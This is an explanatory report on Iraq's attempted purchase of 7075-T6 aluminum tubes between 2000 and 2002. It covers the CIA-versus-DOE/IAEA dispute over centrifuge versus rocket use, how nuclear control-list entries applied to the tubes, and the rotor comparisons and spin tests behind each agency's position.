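# Iraq's aluminum tubes and disputes over what a control list covers, from centrifuge parts to AI chips

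## The tubes Iraq tried to buy and the dispute in outline

Between 2000 and 2002, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes abroad, and US intelligence agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed Iraq meant to turn them into the spinning parts of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The Department of Energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, thought that Iraq more likely wanted them for small artillery rockets. The US government sided with the CIA and used the tubes as a main piece of evidence in its case for the invasion of March 2003.

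The postwar search found no centrifuge program behind the tubes. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that looked for banned weapons after the invasion, reported in September 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that it had found no concerted effort to restart it. The group concluded that Iraq's wish to produce 81 mm rockets best explained the purchases, as summarized in the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate's intelligence committee judged that the information the agencies held before the war already pointed to rockets.

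The tubes were a dual-use item, meaning they had both a controlled use and ordinary uses, and UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing them on its own account whatever it meant to do with them. Both camps accepted that. They disagreed about what the tubes' match with a control list showed, and they mixed together three questions that have separate answers. The first is capability, or whether the tubes could work as a centrifuge part at all, if need be after modification. The second is suitability, or how well they fit that work compared with what an engineer would normally choose. The third is intended use, or what the buyer meant to do with them. The same questions come up with AI chips and servers that are near the limits of an export-control or declaration list.

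The shipment of metal tubes caused such alarm partly because US agencies remembered having underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons program and had come much nearer to a bomb than the agencies had believed. Inspections stopped in 1998. The WMD Commission found that as late as December 2000 the agencies saw no major step toward rebuilding the program, but they had very little information from inside the country. The tubes surfaced after that, and David Kay, the chief US arms inspector after the 2003 invasion, called them the only physical evidence the government had of Iraqi weapons programs, in an interview for Barstow, Broad and Gerth's *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004).

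### The object

David Albright's *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003) is the fullest public account of the tubes and their purchase. Albright had worked with the IAEA's inspection team in the 1990s and began publicly criticizing the CIA's case in September 2002. He interviewed two of the middlemen, so parts of the account rely on what they told him.

Each tube was 900 mm long, about the length of a baseball bat, with an outer diameter of 81 mm, somewhat wider than a soft-drink can. The wall was 3.3 mm thick, leaving a bore of 74.4 mm. Given the alloy's density, a tube would weigh roughly two kilograms. The tubes were made of 7075-T6 aluminum; "T6" refers to a particular heat treatment. Alloys in the 7000 series are very strong and hard, but they are difficult to weld and corrode in moisture. Few companies have the equipment to extrude them into tubes, which involves forcing the heated metal through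 a die.

The buyer also wanted the tubes anodized, which gives aluminum a thin, hard layer of oxide that protects it against the weather. The order did not specify a finish for the inside, and the inner surface of at least the first tubes came out rough. The mill wrapped them in paper and packed them in ordinary open-sided wooden crates.

### What a centrifuge rotor does and what a rocket motor tube does

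Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb typically requires uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. A gas centrifuge raises that share a little at a time. Its rotor, a thin-walled tube capped at both ends, spins at very high speed inside a casing while operators feed in uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound. According to a supplement to the Defense Intelligence Agency's Military Intelligence Digest (MID), *Iraq* (2001), the spin presses the gas into a thin layer against the rotor wall, and the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move closer to the wall than the lighter ones. Gas drawn from the right place is therefore slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates so little that engineers pipe many together into a "cascade", with each stage feeding the next. The agency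 estimated that making enough material for one or two weapons a year typically takes several thousand centrifuges running nearly full time. Faster rotors separate the gas better but put more strain on their walls, so designers want a material that is strong for its weight.

The motor tube of an unguided rocket has a shorter working life. It is the rocket's combustion chamber, where solid propellant burns and produces hot gas that drives the rocket forward as it escapes through a rear nozzle. The wall has to hold the pressure of the gas without bursting or swelling, and it has to be light because extra weight reduces the rocket's range. The Department of Energy's technical note *Iraq* (2002) explains that the stresses in a centrifuge come from rotation, while those in a solid-fuel rocket motor come from internal pressure, and that manufacturers commonly check motor cases by filling them with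 liquid under pressure. The Iraqi rocket was fired from a ground launcher holding 48, so the tube also had to slide cleanly out of the launcher. Iraqi workshops shortened the raw tubes slightly and machined threads into them.

Both jobs call for a round, light and very strong tube. That overlap is the root of the whole dispute.

### The order, the seizure and the later orders

The buyer was Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, the state body that made and bought arms. In 2000, by Albright's account, it secretly approached a Baghdad trader, Ahmed al Barak, for 60,000 tubes and gave him about $900,000, or $15 a tube. Barak turned to the Atlantic Trading and Communications Corporation in Amman, Jordan. Its owner, Bashir Ibrahim, was an Iraqi who had worked with the commission for 20 years before leaving Iraq.

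Ibrahim then needed a mill. A company in Bahrain could not extrude the alloy, and Russian firms wanted as much as $37 a tube. He ended up with International Aluminum Supply, an Australian company headed by Garry Cordukes. A firm representing the Kam Kiu Aluminum Extrusion Company, a Chinese mill near Hong Kong, owned half of it. Ibrahim said he telephoned the Australians, but Cordukes said his staff found the request on an aluminum industry website.

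Kam Kiu had never made a tube of this diameter. Cordukes sent samples 70 mm wide, but the Jordanian company insisted on 81 mm and the mill agreed. The mill used a more common kind of anodizing instead of the thin chromate coating that Ibrahim wanted. By May 2001 it had finished only about 2,000 tubes.

By then Australian intelligence knew about the order. In April or early May a defense official told Cordukes that the tubes might go on from Jordan to Iraq for military use, but did not ask him to cancel. At a second meeting the official asked for a sample, and Cordukes brought one or two back from China and handed them over at Sydney airport. Having heard nothing more, the mill shipped its first container, which left Hong Kong on May 26. Within days of the container leaving the plant, a Chinese official telephoned the mill to say that the United States objected and would do whatever it took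 to keep the shipment from reaching Jordan. Kam Kiu stopped production. It could not recall the container, but it held back the original bill of lading, which anyone in Jordan would need to claim the goods.

Cordukes asked his customer what the tubes were for. Ibrahim replied that a Canadian firm would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from that firm, signed by Bob Abraham, supported his account. Two years later Albright telephoned Abraham, who admitted to being Ibrahim.

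Jordan seized the container in June 2001. Participants' estimates of its contents range from 2,000 to 3,000 tubes. According to a passage reprinted by National Review, the Iraqi agent tried to get the tubes released by claiming they would become race-car components in Lebanon.

Iraq kept trying to buy tubes after the seizure. It passed the contract to the Al Najah General Trading Company, which worked mainly through the Dubai branch of an Indian firm, TT S.A. Prices had risen, so Barak's money would now buy only 54,000 tubes, and Iraq ordered a further 60,000, giving the total of 114,000 cited in later accounts. Barak remained liable for the missing 6,000 and fled the country rather than pay or go to jail. TT S.A. tried suppliers in Austria, France, Italy, Germany and Turkey, but Al Najah obtained no tubes and had defaulted by the end of 2002. Al Najah's requests specified tighter tolerances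 (the permitted deviations from a stated dimension) than the order that Jordan had intercepted, and the CIA came to rely heavily on that change in arguing its side of the dispute.

### Who held which view

The six bodies discussed here agreed that Iraq could have made centrifuge rotors from the tubes by modifying them. They disagreed on other points, and the summary of their positions below is based mainly on the WMD Commission's account.

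| Body | What it is | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | The main US civilian foreign intelligence agency | The tubes were most likely for centrifuges and were compelling evidence of a renewed enrichment program |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | The Pentagon's intelligence agency | Agreed with the CIA; rockets were possible but unlikely |
| National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) | The US Army's experts on conventional weapons | The tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies |
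| Department of Energy (DOE) | The department that runs the US nuclear weapons complex and its laboratories | The tubes could become rotors but did not suit the job; rockets were more likely |
| Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | The State Department's intelligence bureau | Agreed with DOE |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The UN's nuclear inspectors | The tubes were usable in a centrifuge but not directly suited to it; they were likely for rockets |

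The agencies split somewhat differently over the tubes than over Iraq's nuclear program. DOE doubted that the tubes were for such a program but believed, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding one. Only INR dissented on both points. It did little technical work of its own; Levi (2004), in *Technical Difficulties*, credits the State Department's analysts mainly with the good sense to defer to DOE.

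### Timeline

- 2000: Iraq's arms commission asks Barak for 60,000 tubes. Cordukes has a contract to supply them by the end of the year or early in 2001.
- March 2001: US agencies learn that Iraq is looking for tubes of 7075-T6 aluminum.
- April 10, 2001: The CIA reports that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". DOE answers the next day with reasons for doubt, as Barstow and colleagues recount.
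- May 9, 2001: DOE reports that Iraq had earlier used tubes of the same dimensions to make rockets.
- June 2001: Jordan seizes the first container.
- August 17, 2001: DOE's centrifuge specialists issue a detailed analysis that favors rockets.
- November 30, 2001: The DIA publishes its view, in the MID supplement, that conventional military uses are unlikely.
- September 8, 2002: *The New York Times* carries the centrifuge claim on its front page, and senior officials repeat it on television the same day.
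- October 2002: The National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, adopts the CIA's position. DOE and INR dissent.
- November 27, 2002: IAEA inspectors resume work in Iraq.
- January 8, 2003: The IAEA gives a preliminary assessment that the tubes are "not directly suitable" for enrichment and are consistent with rockets, as The Washington Post (2003) reported.
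- February 5, 2003: Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the centrifuge case to the UN Security Council.
- March 7, 2003: The IAEA tells the Security Council that it has found no evidence of any intended use other than rockets. The invasion begins later that month.
- July 2004: The Senate intelligence committee publishes its report on prewar intelligence.
- September 30, 2004: The Iraq Survey Group publishes its findings.
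- March 31, 2005: The WMD Commission reports to the president that the agencies misjudged Iraq's nuclear program chiefly because they misread the purpose of the tubes.

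## What the control lists said about the tubes

Governments control exports by publishing lists of items, and each entry sets the conditions an object must meet to be covered. Some conditions are parameter tests, which concern measurable properties such as strength, diameter or computing performance. Others are design-purpose tests, which depend on what the item was designed for. Nuclear lists typically use the words "especially designed or prepared"; the US entry for AI chips uses "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A laboratory can settle a parameter test by measuring one sample, but a design-purpose test usually also requires evidence from outside the object, such as drawings, contracts and the history of similar products.

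Iraq's tubes met every measurable condition in the nuclear lists, but whether they legally counted as centrifuge parts depended on a few words about purpose.

### The aluminum entry in the dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers specifically nuclear equipment, such as reactors and centrifuge parts, which members agree to export only under IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting). Its dual-use list covers industrial goods such as machine tools and strong alloys. The South African Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002) reproduces the dual-use list of March 2000, the version in force when Jordan seized the tubes.

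Entry 2.C.1 covers aluminum alloys that are "capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 460 MPa or more" at room temperature and come as tubes or solid cylinders "with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm". Ultimate tensile strength is the greatest pull, per unit of cross-sectional area, that a material withstands before it breaks. Standard engineering tables give about 570 megapascals (MPa) for 7075-T6, and Iraq's tubes were 81 mm across, so they met both conditions.

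Under a technical note, the words "capable of" extend the entry to alloys that have not yet been heat-treated, so a buyer cannot avoid the control by ordering soft tubes and hardening them after delivery. The entry sets no limit on wall thickness, length or tolerance. It also covers solid bars, which would have to be bored out before they could be used as rotors.

The aluminum entry also doesn't mention use, and it makes no exception for rockets, aircraft or anything else. The suppliers wrote exceptions based on purpose elsewhere in the same list. The robot entry excludes robots "specially designed for non-nuclear industrial applications", with car-painting booths as the example, and the tungsten entry excludes parts specially designed as weights or gamma-ray collimators.

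Because of its diameter threshold, the entry oddly covers an 81 mm rocket tube but not a 70 mm one made of the same alloy. Albright points out that 70 mm is the standard diameter for rockets that the United States and Canada use. The US Navy's 70 mm Mark 66 motor has a chamber made of 7075-T6 tubing.

Parameter tests can still be hard to apply. The Serbian Customs Administration (2020) warns its officers that control lists seldom name alloys and instead give their properties, while shipping papers use many different alloy names. An officer who reads "7075-T6" on an invoice has to know, or look up, that this alloy's strength is above 460 MPa. But the answer can be looked up, so two competent officers should reach the same one.

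For most buyers, a match with this entry means the seller needs a license. The group's guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2003), call on supplier states to set up licensing procedures for listed items. Before approving a sale, the supplier should get a statement from the end user on what the items are for and where they will go, and an assurance that they will not be used in a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel-cycle plant. The supplier should refuse if the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Members carry out the guidelines through their own laws, and China, where the mill was, joined the group only in 2004. Iraq's purchase was unlawful under separate UN rules.

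### The rotor-tube entry in the trigger list

The trigger list has an entry for the centrifuge part itself. In the March 2000 version, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev. 4/Part 1* (2000), entry 5.1.1(b) covers "especially designed or prepared thin-walled cylinders". The wall can be up to 12 mm thick, and the diameter must be between 75 and 400 mm. The cylinder must be made of one of a few materials that are strong for their weight. An explanatory note includes aluminum alloys capable of a strength of 0.46 × 10⁹ newtons per square meter (460 MPa).

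Annex II of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol has the same wording. The protocol is a template for agreements under which states give the agency more information, including reports on their exports of equipment listed in the annex. Iraq had not signed such an agreement at the time.

Iraq's tubes also met all of these measured conditions, but so would many other tubes, because the ranges include any strong-alloy tube of moderate size, whether for an aircraft strut or a rocket. Only the phrase "especially designed or prepared" distinguishes a rotor from these other tubes.

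The phrase comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires safeguards in connection with exports of equipment made specially for processing, using or producing nuclear material. The entry doesn't define it, but the introductory note describes a rotor that spins with a wall speed of around 300 meters per second or more and has parts made to very close tolerances. The note adds that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". That remark is about the centrifuge's stationary parts, which are easy to make and needed in large numbers, so it does not directly support the inference that a large order of tubes was for rotors.

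"Designed" and "prepared" may also apply at different times. An engineer designs a part before anyone makes it, but a workshop can later prepare a general-purpose tube for a centrifuge by cutting and machining it. On that reading, the entry could exclude a tube sitting in a Jordanian customs yard but cover it after a few days of machining in Iraq. The purpose of a design also doesn't settle the buyer's intended use, because a buyer could order tubes made to a rocket drawing and plan to convert some of them for centrifuges.

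The two lists are meant to fit together. For example, the dual-use list covers all frequency changers, the power supplies that drive centrifuge motors, with a certain output and stability. A cross-reference points to the trigger list for those made especially for centrifuges. The aluminum entry has no cross-reference, but its thresholds of 460 MPa and 75 mm both reappear in the rotor-tube entry. The suppliers probably based them on the rotor. If so, a match with the dual-use entry shows that a tube is the kind of stock from which someone could make a rotor. That is some evidence of capability, but it doesn't establish whether the tube is suitable for a rotor or intended for one.

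The numbers have since changed. US nuclear export rules, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, cover rotor tubes up to 650 mm in diameter, but still only those "especially designed or prepared".

### The monitoring plan that bound Iraq

Iraq was under stricter rules than other buyers. In resolution 715 of 1991, the UN Security Council approved a plan for the IAEA to monitor Iraqi industry for signs of nuclear work. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states without their consent. Annex 3 of the plan lists the items the monitoring covered.

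Aluminum alloys were on that list, but Iraq could have strong aluminum under supervision. *Alphabetic Item Descriptions and Their Corresponding Commodity Designator Codes*, an index to the 1995 version, lists the alloys at paragraph 3 without an asterisk. Centrifuge baffles, bearings and housings have one, as do cruise missiles and several chemical warfare agents, so it appears to mark items that Iraq could not have at all.

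The agency revised the annex in 2001. Aluminum alloys are item 2 on the contents page of the IAEA's *Annexe 3 du Plan de l'AIEA* (2001), again without an asterisk. The revision took effect on September 1, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 August 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001). The old list, which applied to the tubes seized in Jordan, and the new list, which applied to any purchase after September 1, both had an aluminum entry.

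According to Albright, Iraq could possess aluminum tubing above a certain strength only if it imported the tubing through the UN, used it for civilian or other permitted purposes, and let inspectors monitor it. The secret order through private traders met none of those conditions.

Two duties went with the list:

- **Notification.** Under the United Nations' *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, both "Iraq, as importer, and the Government of the supplier, as exporter" had to notify transfers of listed items.
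- **Declaration.** Iraq had to tell the IAEA every January and July what listed items it held. It did so from 1994 to 1998, then stopped when the inspectors left, and handed over the missing declarations only in the autumn of 2002, as the IAEA (2003) reported to the Security Council.

The Department of Energy was the leading skeptic of the centrifuge theory, but it wrote in a technical note of September 13, 2002 that Iraq had to declare all stocks of such tubes, including new acquisitions, "regardless of their end use". According to the same note, inspectors in 1996 found 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, which Iraq had declared to the UN, and concluded that the factory was indeed making rockets. Tubes that matched the list had therefore been in Iraq for years with the inspectors' knowledge, and no one had treated them as centrifuge parts.

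The table sets the tubes against the three sets of entries.

| List and entry | Measured conditions | Iraq's tubes | Words on purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' dual-use list, 2.C.1 | Aluminum alloy capable of 460 MPa or more; outside diameter above 75 mm | About 570 MPa; 81 mm | None | Covered |
| Suppliers' trigger list and Model Additional Protocol, 5.1.1(b) | Wall of 12 mm or less; diameter 75 to 400 mm; aluminum alloy capable of 460 MPa or more | 3.3 mm; 81 mm; about 570 MPa | "Especially designed or prepared" | Measured conditions met; coverage depends on purpose |
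| UN monitoring plan for Iraq, Annex 3, aluminum alloys | Tubing above a set strength | Above it | None for the duty to declare | Covered; Iraq had to declare such tubes whatever their use |

### Why no purpose would have made the purchase lawful

On January 27, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the attempt to buy the tubes was "prohibited", according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the war. The written report that the IAEA submitted that day cites the conventional arms embargo, in paragraph 24(a) of resolution 687, which bars the supply to Iraq of "components of arms and related materiel". Without that citation, ElBaradei's remark could sound like a finding that Iraq had broken its nuclear obligations.

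The embargo applied to the tubes because they were rocket parts. Resolution 687 let Iraq keep small artillery rockets, whose range was well under its 150 km limit for missiles, but Iraq could not import parts for them. So when Iraqi officials answered the nuclear charge by saying the tubes were for rockets, they were admitting to a breach of the embargo.

A centrifuge purpose would have been unlawful as well. Resolution 707 prohibited all nuclear activity in Iraq apart from medical, agricultural and industrial uses of radioisotopes. Even if the tubes had been for car parts, as the cover stories claimed, buying them in secret would have been unlawful, since civilian buyers of strong aluminum tubing still had to go through the UN. Under the UN Security Council's later *Goods review list* (2002), military goods remained barred outright and could not go to review, while the inspectors evaluated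 dual-use goods case by case.

So one could tell that Iraq had broken the rules without knowing what the tubes were for. In its January report, the IAEA said without qualification that resolution 687 prohibited the attempt to acquire them. It was more careful about their purpose. The tubes appeared "prima facie" to be for rockets, but the agency had not finished assessing whether Iraq might have meant to modify them for centrifuges later.

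### Whether the breach was evidence of a weapons program

When Colin Powell made the case for war to the Security Council in February 2003, he said that Iraq had no business buying the tubes for any purpose, because they were banned for Iraq. He was right about the law, but he said this while arguing that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear program, and a listener could easily take the breach as support for that argument.

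It is reasonable to be suspicious of a government that tries to get an item on a nuclear list without the UN's knowledge. Experienced export officials evidently think a record of illicit buying matters. The suppliers' guidelines of May 2003 say that a state deciding whether to license a sale should consider whether the buyer has engaged in "clandestine or illegal procurement activities" and whether the buyer's country is keeping its non-proliferation obligations.

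It matters for their decision, which is whether to sell. A modest risk of diversion is reason enough to refuse a license, and a wrong refusal costs a lost sale. The intelligence agencies had to decide which of two uses was the likelier, and for that a fact helps only if it is more probable under one use than under the other. In the form of Bayes' rule:

odds of centrifuges over rockets, given the breach = odds before × (probability of a breach if for centrifuges ÷ probability of a breach if for rockets)

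Iraq could not lawfully import the tubes for either centrifuges or rockets. If it bought them abroad, the probability of a breach was therefore close to one for either use, and so was the ratio of the two probabilities. An analyst who thought rockets three times as likely as centrifuges before learning of the breach should have thought the same afterwards.

It was reasonable to infer from the illegal purchase that the tubes were for something military. An Iraqi factory that wanted tubing for car parts could have applied through the UN, so it would have had less reason to buy in secret. Both sides in the dispute among the agencies already believed the tubes were military, and they disagreed about the specific use.

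The breach did show that Iraq would defy the Security Council when it wanted something badly enough. That would have been informative about a country with a clean record, but Iraq had been evading the sanctions to supply its conventional forces, so one more illicit order added little. How carefully Iraq hid the purchase could be more informative, because a buyer might hide centrifuge parts more carefully than rocket parts, but that evidence comes from how Iraq made the purchase, not from the list.

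### The US attempt to make a purpose test objective

If the measured conditions cannot separate rotors from rocket tubes, the distinction depends on the words about purpose, which are hard to apply consistently. The suppliers knew that their lists had unresolved problems of this kind. In a general note to the March 2000 dual-use list, they promised that governments would "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts".

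The United States has gone further than most countries in trying to define such words. In 2013 the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of most dual-use goods, adopted a general definition of "specially designed", and the State Department adopted a parallel one for munitions. Export lawyers call the method "catch and release" because it starts with a broad rule that catches too many items, then releases any that meet one of several exclusions.

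The definition covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or functions described in the entry. It also covers any part, component, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. The exclusions apply only to parts, components, accessories and software. Screws, washers, springs, wire and similar small hardware are excluded regardless of their use, as is any part that the government has already classified as uncontrolled. A part is also excluded if it matches, in function, performance, form and fit, one that a manufacturer already produces for an unlisted product. The remaining exclusions depend on what the developer intended, for example that the part would serve both listed and unlisted products, or that it was a general-purpose part for no particular product.

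Those last exclusions depend on intent, which the exporter must prove with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts, that together establish the purpose. Without them the exclusion is unavailable. Officials therefore examine records and compare parts instead of judging someone's state of mind, so two officials have a fair chance of reaching the same answer.

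Several questions still require judgment. One is which of an item's properties are "peculiarly responsible" for its performance. A tube of 7075-T6 aluminum is strong enough for a rotor, but so is every other tube of that alloy, and it is unclear whether a strength they all share should count. Another is whether a change in a part's form serves only to make it fit a different machine or does something more. Old design documents can also support more than one conclusion.

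The definition does not apply to centrifuge rotor tubes, for which the US nuclear rules keep the older phrase. Even if it did, it would have helped little with Iraq's tubes. Its exclusions separate controlled goods from ordinary ones, and military rockets are themselves on the US munitions list. A tube developed for a rocket would therefore still be controlled, but under a different entry, and anyone applying the definition would still have to determine which weapon the tube was for.

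There was also no way to ask for the files on the tubes, which belonged to Iraq's arms commission and its traders, until inspections resumed. An American manufacturer, by contrast, can produce its own design file. By late January 2003 the IAEA had only begun to review the contract documents that Iraq had supplied.

A definition based on an item's development also doesn't settle what its next owner will do with it. A centrifuge engineer could buy tubes that had really been developed as rocket parts and machine them into rotors. US law deals with that risk through separate end-use rules, which can require a license for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to a weapons program.

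## Whether the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors

The agencies agreed that the tubes could become rotors but disagreed about how suitable they were, and public statements often did not distinguish between the two points. Albright records that Condoleezza Rice, then the president's national security adviser, told CNN on September 8, 2002, that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". But the CIA had written in June 2001 that the tubes might also serve as rocket bodies, though it thought this less likely.

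The agreement on capability still mattered in Washington. When CIA officials told policymakers about the dispute, they added that all the agencies thought the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts at the CIA and the DIA treated that agreement as evidence that Iraq was restarting its program. It was weak evidence. If the tubes could not have worked as rotors, the centrifuge theory would have been wrong, but the fact that they could work showed only that the theory was possible. How well the tubes suited a centrifuge is better evidence. A centrifuge engineer who can choose his tubing will usually order tubes that suit the job, so a poor fit makes it less likely that such an engineer placed the order. How much less likely depends on how much choice he had.

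The table sets out the steps of the CIA's technical case and DOE's answer to each.

| The CIA's claim | DOE's answer |
|---|---|
| A tube of 7075-T6 aluminum is strong enough to spin at enrichment speeds | True of a properly made tube |
| The tubes' dimensions match those of known rotors | Only the inner diameter comes close to Zippe's design, and the wall is three times too thick |
| Spin tests showed that the tubes could reach operating speed | The samples failed too soon above that speed to last in service |
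| A large enough plant of such machines could supply material for bombs | The arithmetic is right, but nobody had ever run a plant with such rotors |
| Iraq would build what it could, even if the machine was poor | Iraq had a better design that it had already tested, and would have had to start over with this one |

### What it would take to turn a tube into a rotor

DOE's centrifuge specialists wrote in August 2001 that they saw several workable ways to adapt the tubes. They believed that Iraqi workshops with the right tools could machine the inner and outer surfaces until the wall was thin enough. The most extreme option was to melt the tubes down and start again. If melting counts as modification, saying that the tubes "could be modified" into rotors means little more than that they were made of a suitable alloy.

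Iraq could also have left the wall at 3.3 mm and redesigned the rest of the machine around it. DOE calculated that such a rotor would weigh about three times as much as a normal metal one and carry three times the energy at speed. It expected that Iraq would need a large research effort to learn how to support the rotor. One DOE analyst compared adapting the tubes to turning a Yugo, a cheap Yugoslav car, into a Cadillac. The IAEA's experts thought the adaptation would take years, even for people who knew the work.

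The CIA's case came to depend on heavy machining of the tubes. Its main advocate was an analyst newspapers called Joe, who had worked in the US centrifuge program at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee before the government cancelled it in 1985. According to Albright, Joe first assumed that Iraq would need to do little more than cut the tubes to length, and he compared the resulting rotor's weight with a design by Gernot Zippe, a pioneer of the modern centrifuge. DOE experts pointed out that he had left out the end caps and the baffle, a plate inside the rotor. With those parts the rotor was too heavy, so Joe thinned the wall in his calculation from 3.3 mm to 1.0 mm. He presented the result to IAEA experts in Vienna in July 2001. Some of them had built and run Zippe-type aluminum centrifuges in the 1970s, and they were not persuaded.

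Thinning the wall that far means machining away about 70 percent of the metal in each tube. The finished rotor's precision would then depend on Iraqi machinists rather than on the mill that made the tube.

### The comparison with known rotors

Aluminum rotors date from the early years of the centrifuge. Jesse Beams, an American physicist, developed one type of centrifuge during the Manhattan Project in the 1940s. The Zippe type came out of Soviet work in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and Zippe later described his laboratory machines in an unclassified report in the United States.

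In mid-2001 the CIA reported that the tubes' dimensions "match those of a publicly available gas centrifuge design from the 1950s", meaning Zippe's. The Senate's intelligence committee later found that the dimensions matched none of his designs, which Levi took as a sign of plain technical incompetence. The table gives figures for the Zippe rotor closest to the tubes, a Beams rotor, and the Beams-type machine that Iraq tried to build in the late 1980s. Duralumin is an older aluminum alloy, weaker than 7075-T6.

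| | Iraq's tubes | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor | Iraq's Beams-type rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 96 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm | 84 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm | 651 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm | 6 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 2000-series aluminum | Duralumin | Duralumin |

Published figures for the old machines vary. Albright writes that a common Beams rotor had a wall about 6.3 mm thick, and that Iraq told inspectors its own version was 100 mm in diameter and less than 500 mm long.

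The tubes' inner diameter was within 0.2 mm of that of Zippe's rotor, but they were nearly three times as long and their walls were more than three times as thick. The difference in length mattered least, because a workshop could saw each tube into two rotors of about 400 mm. The difference in wall thickness was harder to explain, and the CIA relied on a figure for Zippe's walls that DOE thought was wrong. The CIA said Zippe's rotors had inner diameters of 68.6 to 76.3 mm, outer diameters of 74.2 to 81.9 mm and walls 2.8 mm thick.

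Zippe's report does not give the thickness of the rotor walls. CIA analysts had worked out from his other specifications that it could be anywhere from 1 mm to about 2.8 mm. DOE analysts asked Zippe, who told them his walls were no thicker than 1 mm. The intelligence officer who oversaw the nuclear part of the October 2002 estimate later maintained that DOE had admitted Zippe built at least one rotor with thicker walls. DOE denied admitting this. In the CIA's defense, Iraqi engineers would probably have had only the same incomplete report to work from.

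But the guess about wall thickness also affected the comparison of outer diameters, because each of the CIA's outer diameters equals the inner diameter plus twice the assumed 2.8 mm wall. With a 1 mm wall, the outer diameters would run from 70.6 to 78.3 mm, and an 81 mm tube would be too wide. The apparent match in outer diameter therefore depended on the assumed wall thickness and was not independent evidence for it.

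For length and wall thickness, the October estimate used the Beams design instead. Levi compared this reasoning to concluding that a creature must be human because it weighs 50 pounds, like a child, and stands six feet tall, like an adult. His objection doesn't rule out a hybrid of the two designs, but a hybrid would lack the main advantage of copying an old design, which is that somebody has already made it work. At a meeting on the draft estimate in September 2002, DOE's analysts asked which design Iraq would follow. The CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

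DIA analysts made a similar claim about Iraq's own machines in the MID's *Iraq Procuring Possible Nuclear-Related Gas Centrifuge Equipment* (2001), calling the tubes' specifications "consistent with earlier Iraqi gas centrifuge rotor designs". But Iraq's aluminum rotor was wider and shorter than the tubes, with a wall nearly twice as thick. Iraq's later rotors were made of carbon fiber or maraging steel, a very strong nickel alloy steel.

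The tubes' anodized coating did not match Zippe's design either. According to Albright, Zippe left his aluminum rotors bare, and they worked well. The DIA's analysts thought an anodized layer would protect a rotor against uranium hexafluoride, which is highly reactive. DOE replied in its technical note of September 2002 that bare aluminum resists the gas, and that anodizing would introduce uncertainties a designer would have to resolve. The coating was a small obstacle to using the tubes, since machining them would probably remove it.

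### The spin tests

The October 2002 estimate cited a laboratory test in which a contractor for the CIA had spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). How hard that was on the tube depends on how fast its wall was moving:

wall speed = π × diameter × revolutions per second

At 60,000 rpm, the outer surface of an 81 mm tube moves at about 254 meters per second, below the roughly 300 meters per second in the suppliers' description of a centrifuge rotor. A Zippe machine with this inner diameter would run at about 90,000 rpm, which for an 81 mm tube gives about 382 meters per second. Stress in a spinning wall rises with the square of its speed, so the test put less than half of the working stress on the tube. The contractor had also not balanced the tube, a step any rotor needs before it can run at full speed. The estimate acknowledged this and called the result a rough indication.

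In January 2003 the contractor tried higher speeds. The first report, dated January 28, described five tests. Four failed or stopped early because of imbalance or equipment problems, and in the fifth a section of tube ran at 90,000 rpm for two hours. DOE's analysts questioned the report, and in May, after the invasion, the CIA issued a corrected version. The contractor had actually run 31 tests. One sample had run at 90,000 rpm for 65 minutes without visible deformation. Three more had reached between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm, where heavy vibration deformed them.

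The CIA concluded that the tubes were strong enough to run at 90,000 rpm and argued that the earlier results did not distinguish weak tubes from faulty test equipment. DOE drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. A rotor in a working plant has to run day and night for years, so DOE wanted it to survive about 20 percent above its operating speed, or 108,000 rpm. The samples that the contractor had properly run to failure broke between 96,000 and 100,100 rpm, only 7 to 11 percent above operating speed. One DOE analyst remarked that revving a car briefly to 6,500 rpm does not prove that it could cross the country that way. In May 2003 DOE wrote that structural flaws in "these specific tubes" would have ruled them out as rotors.

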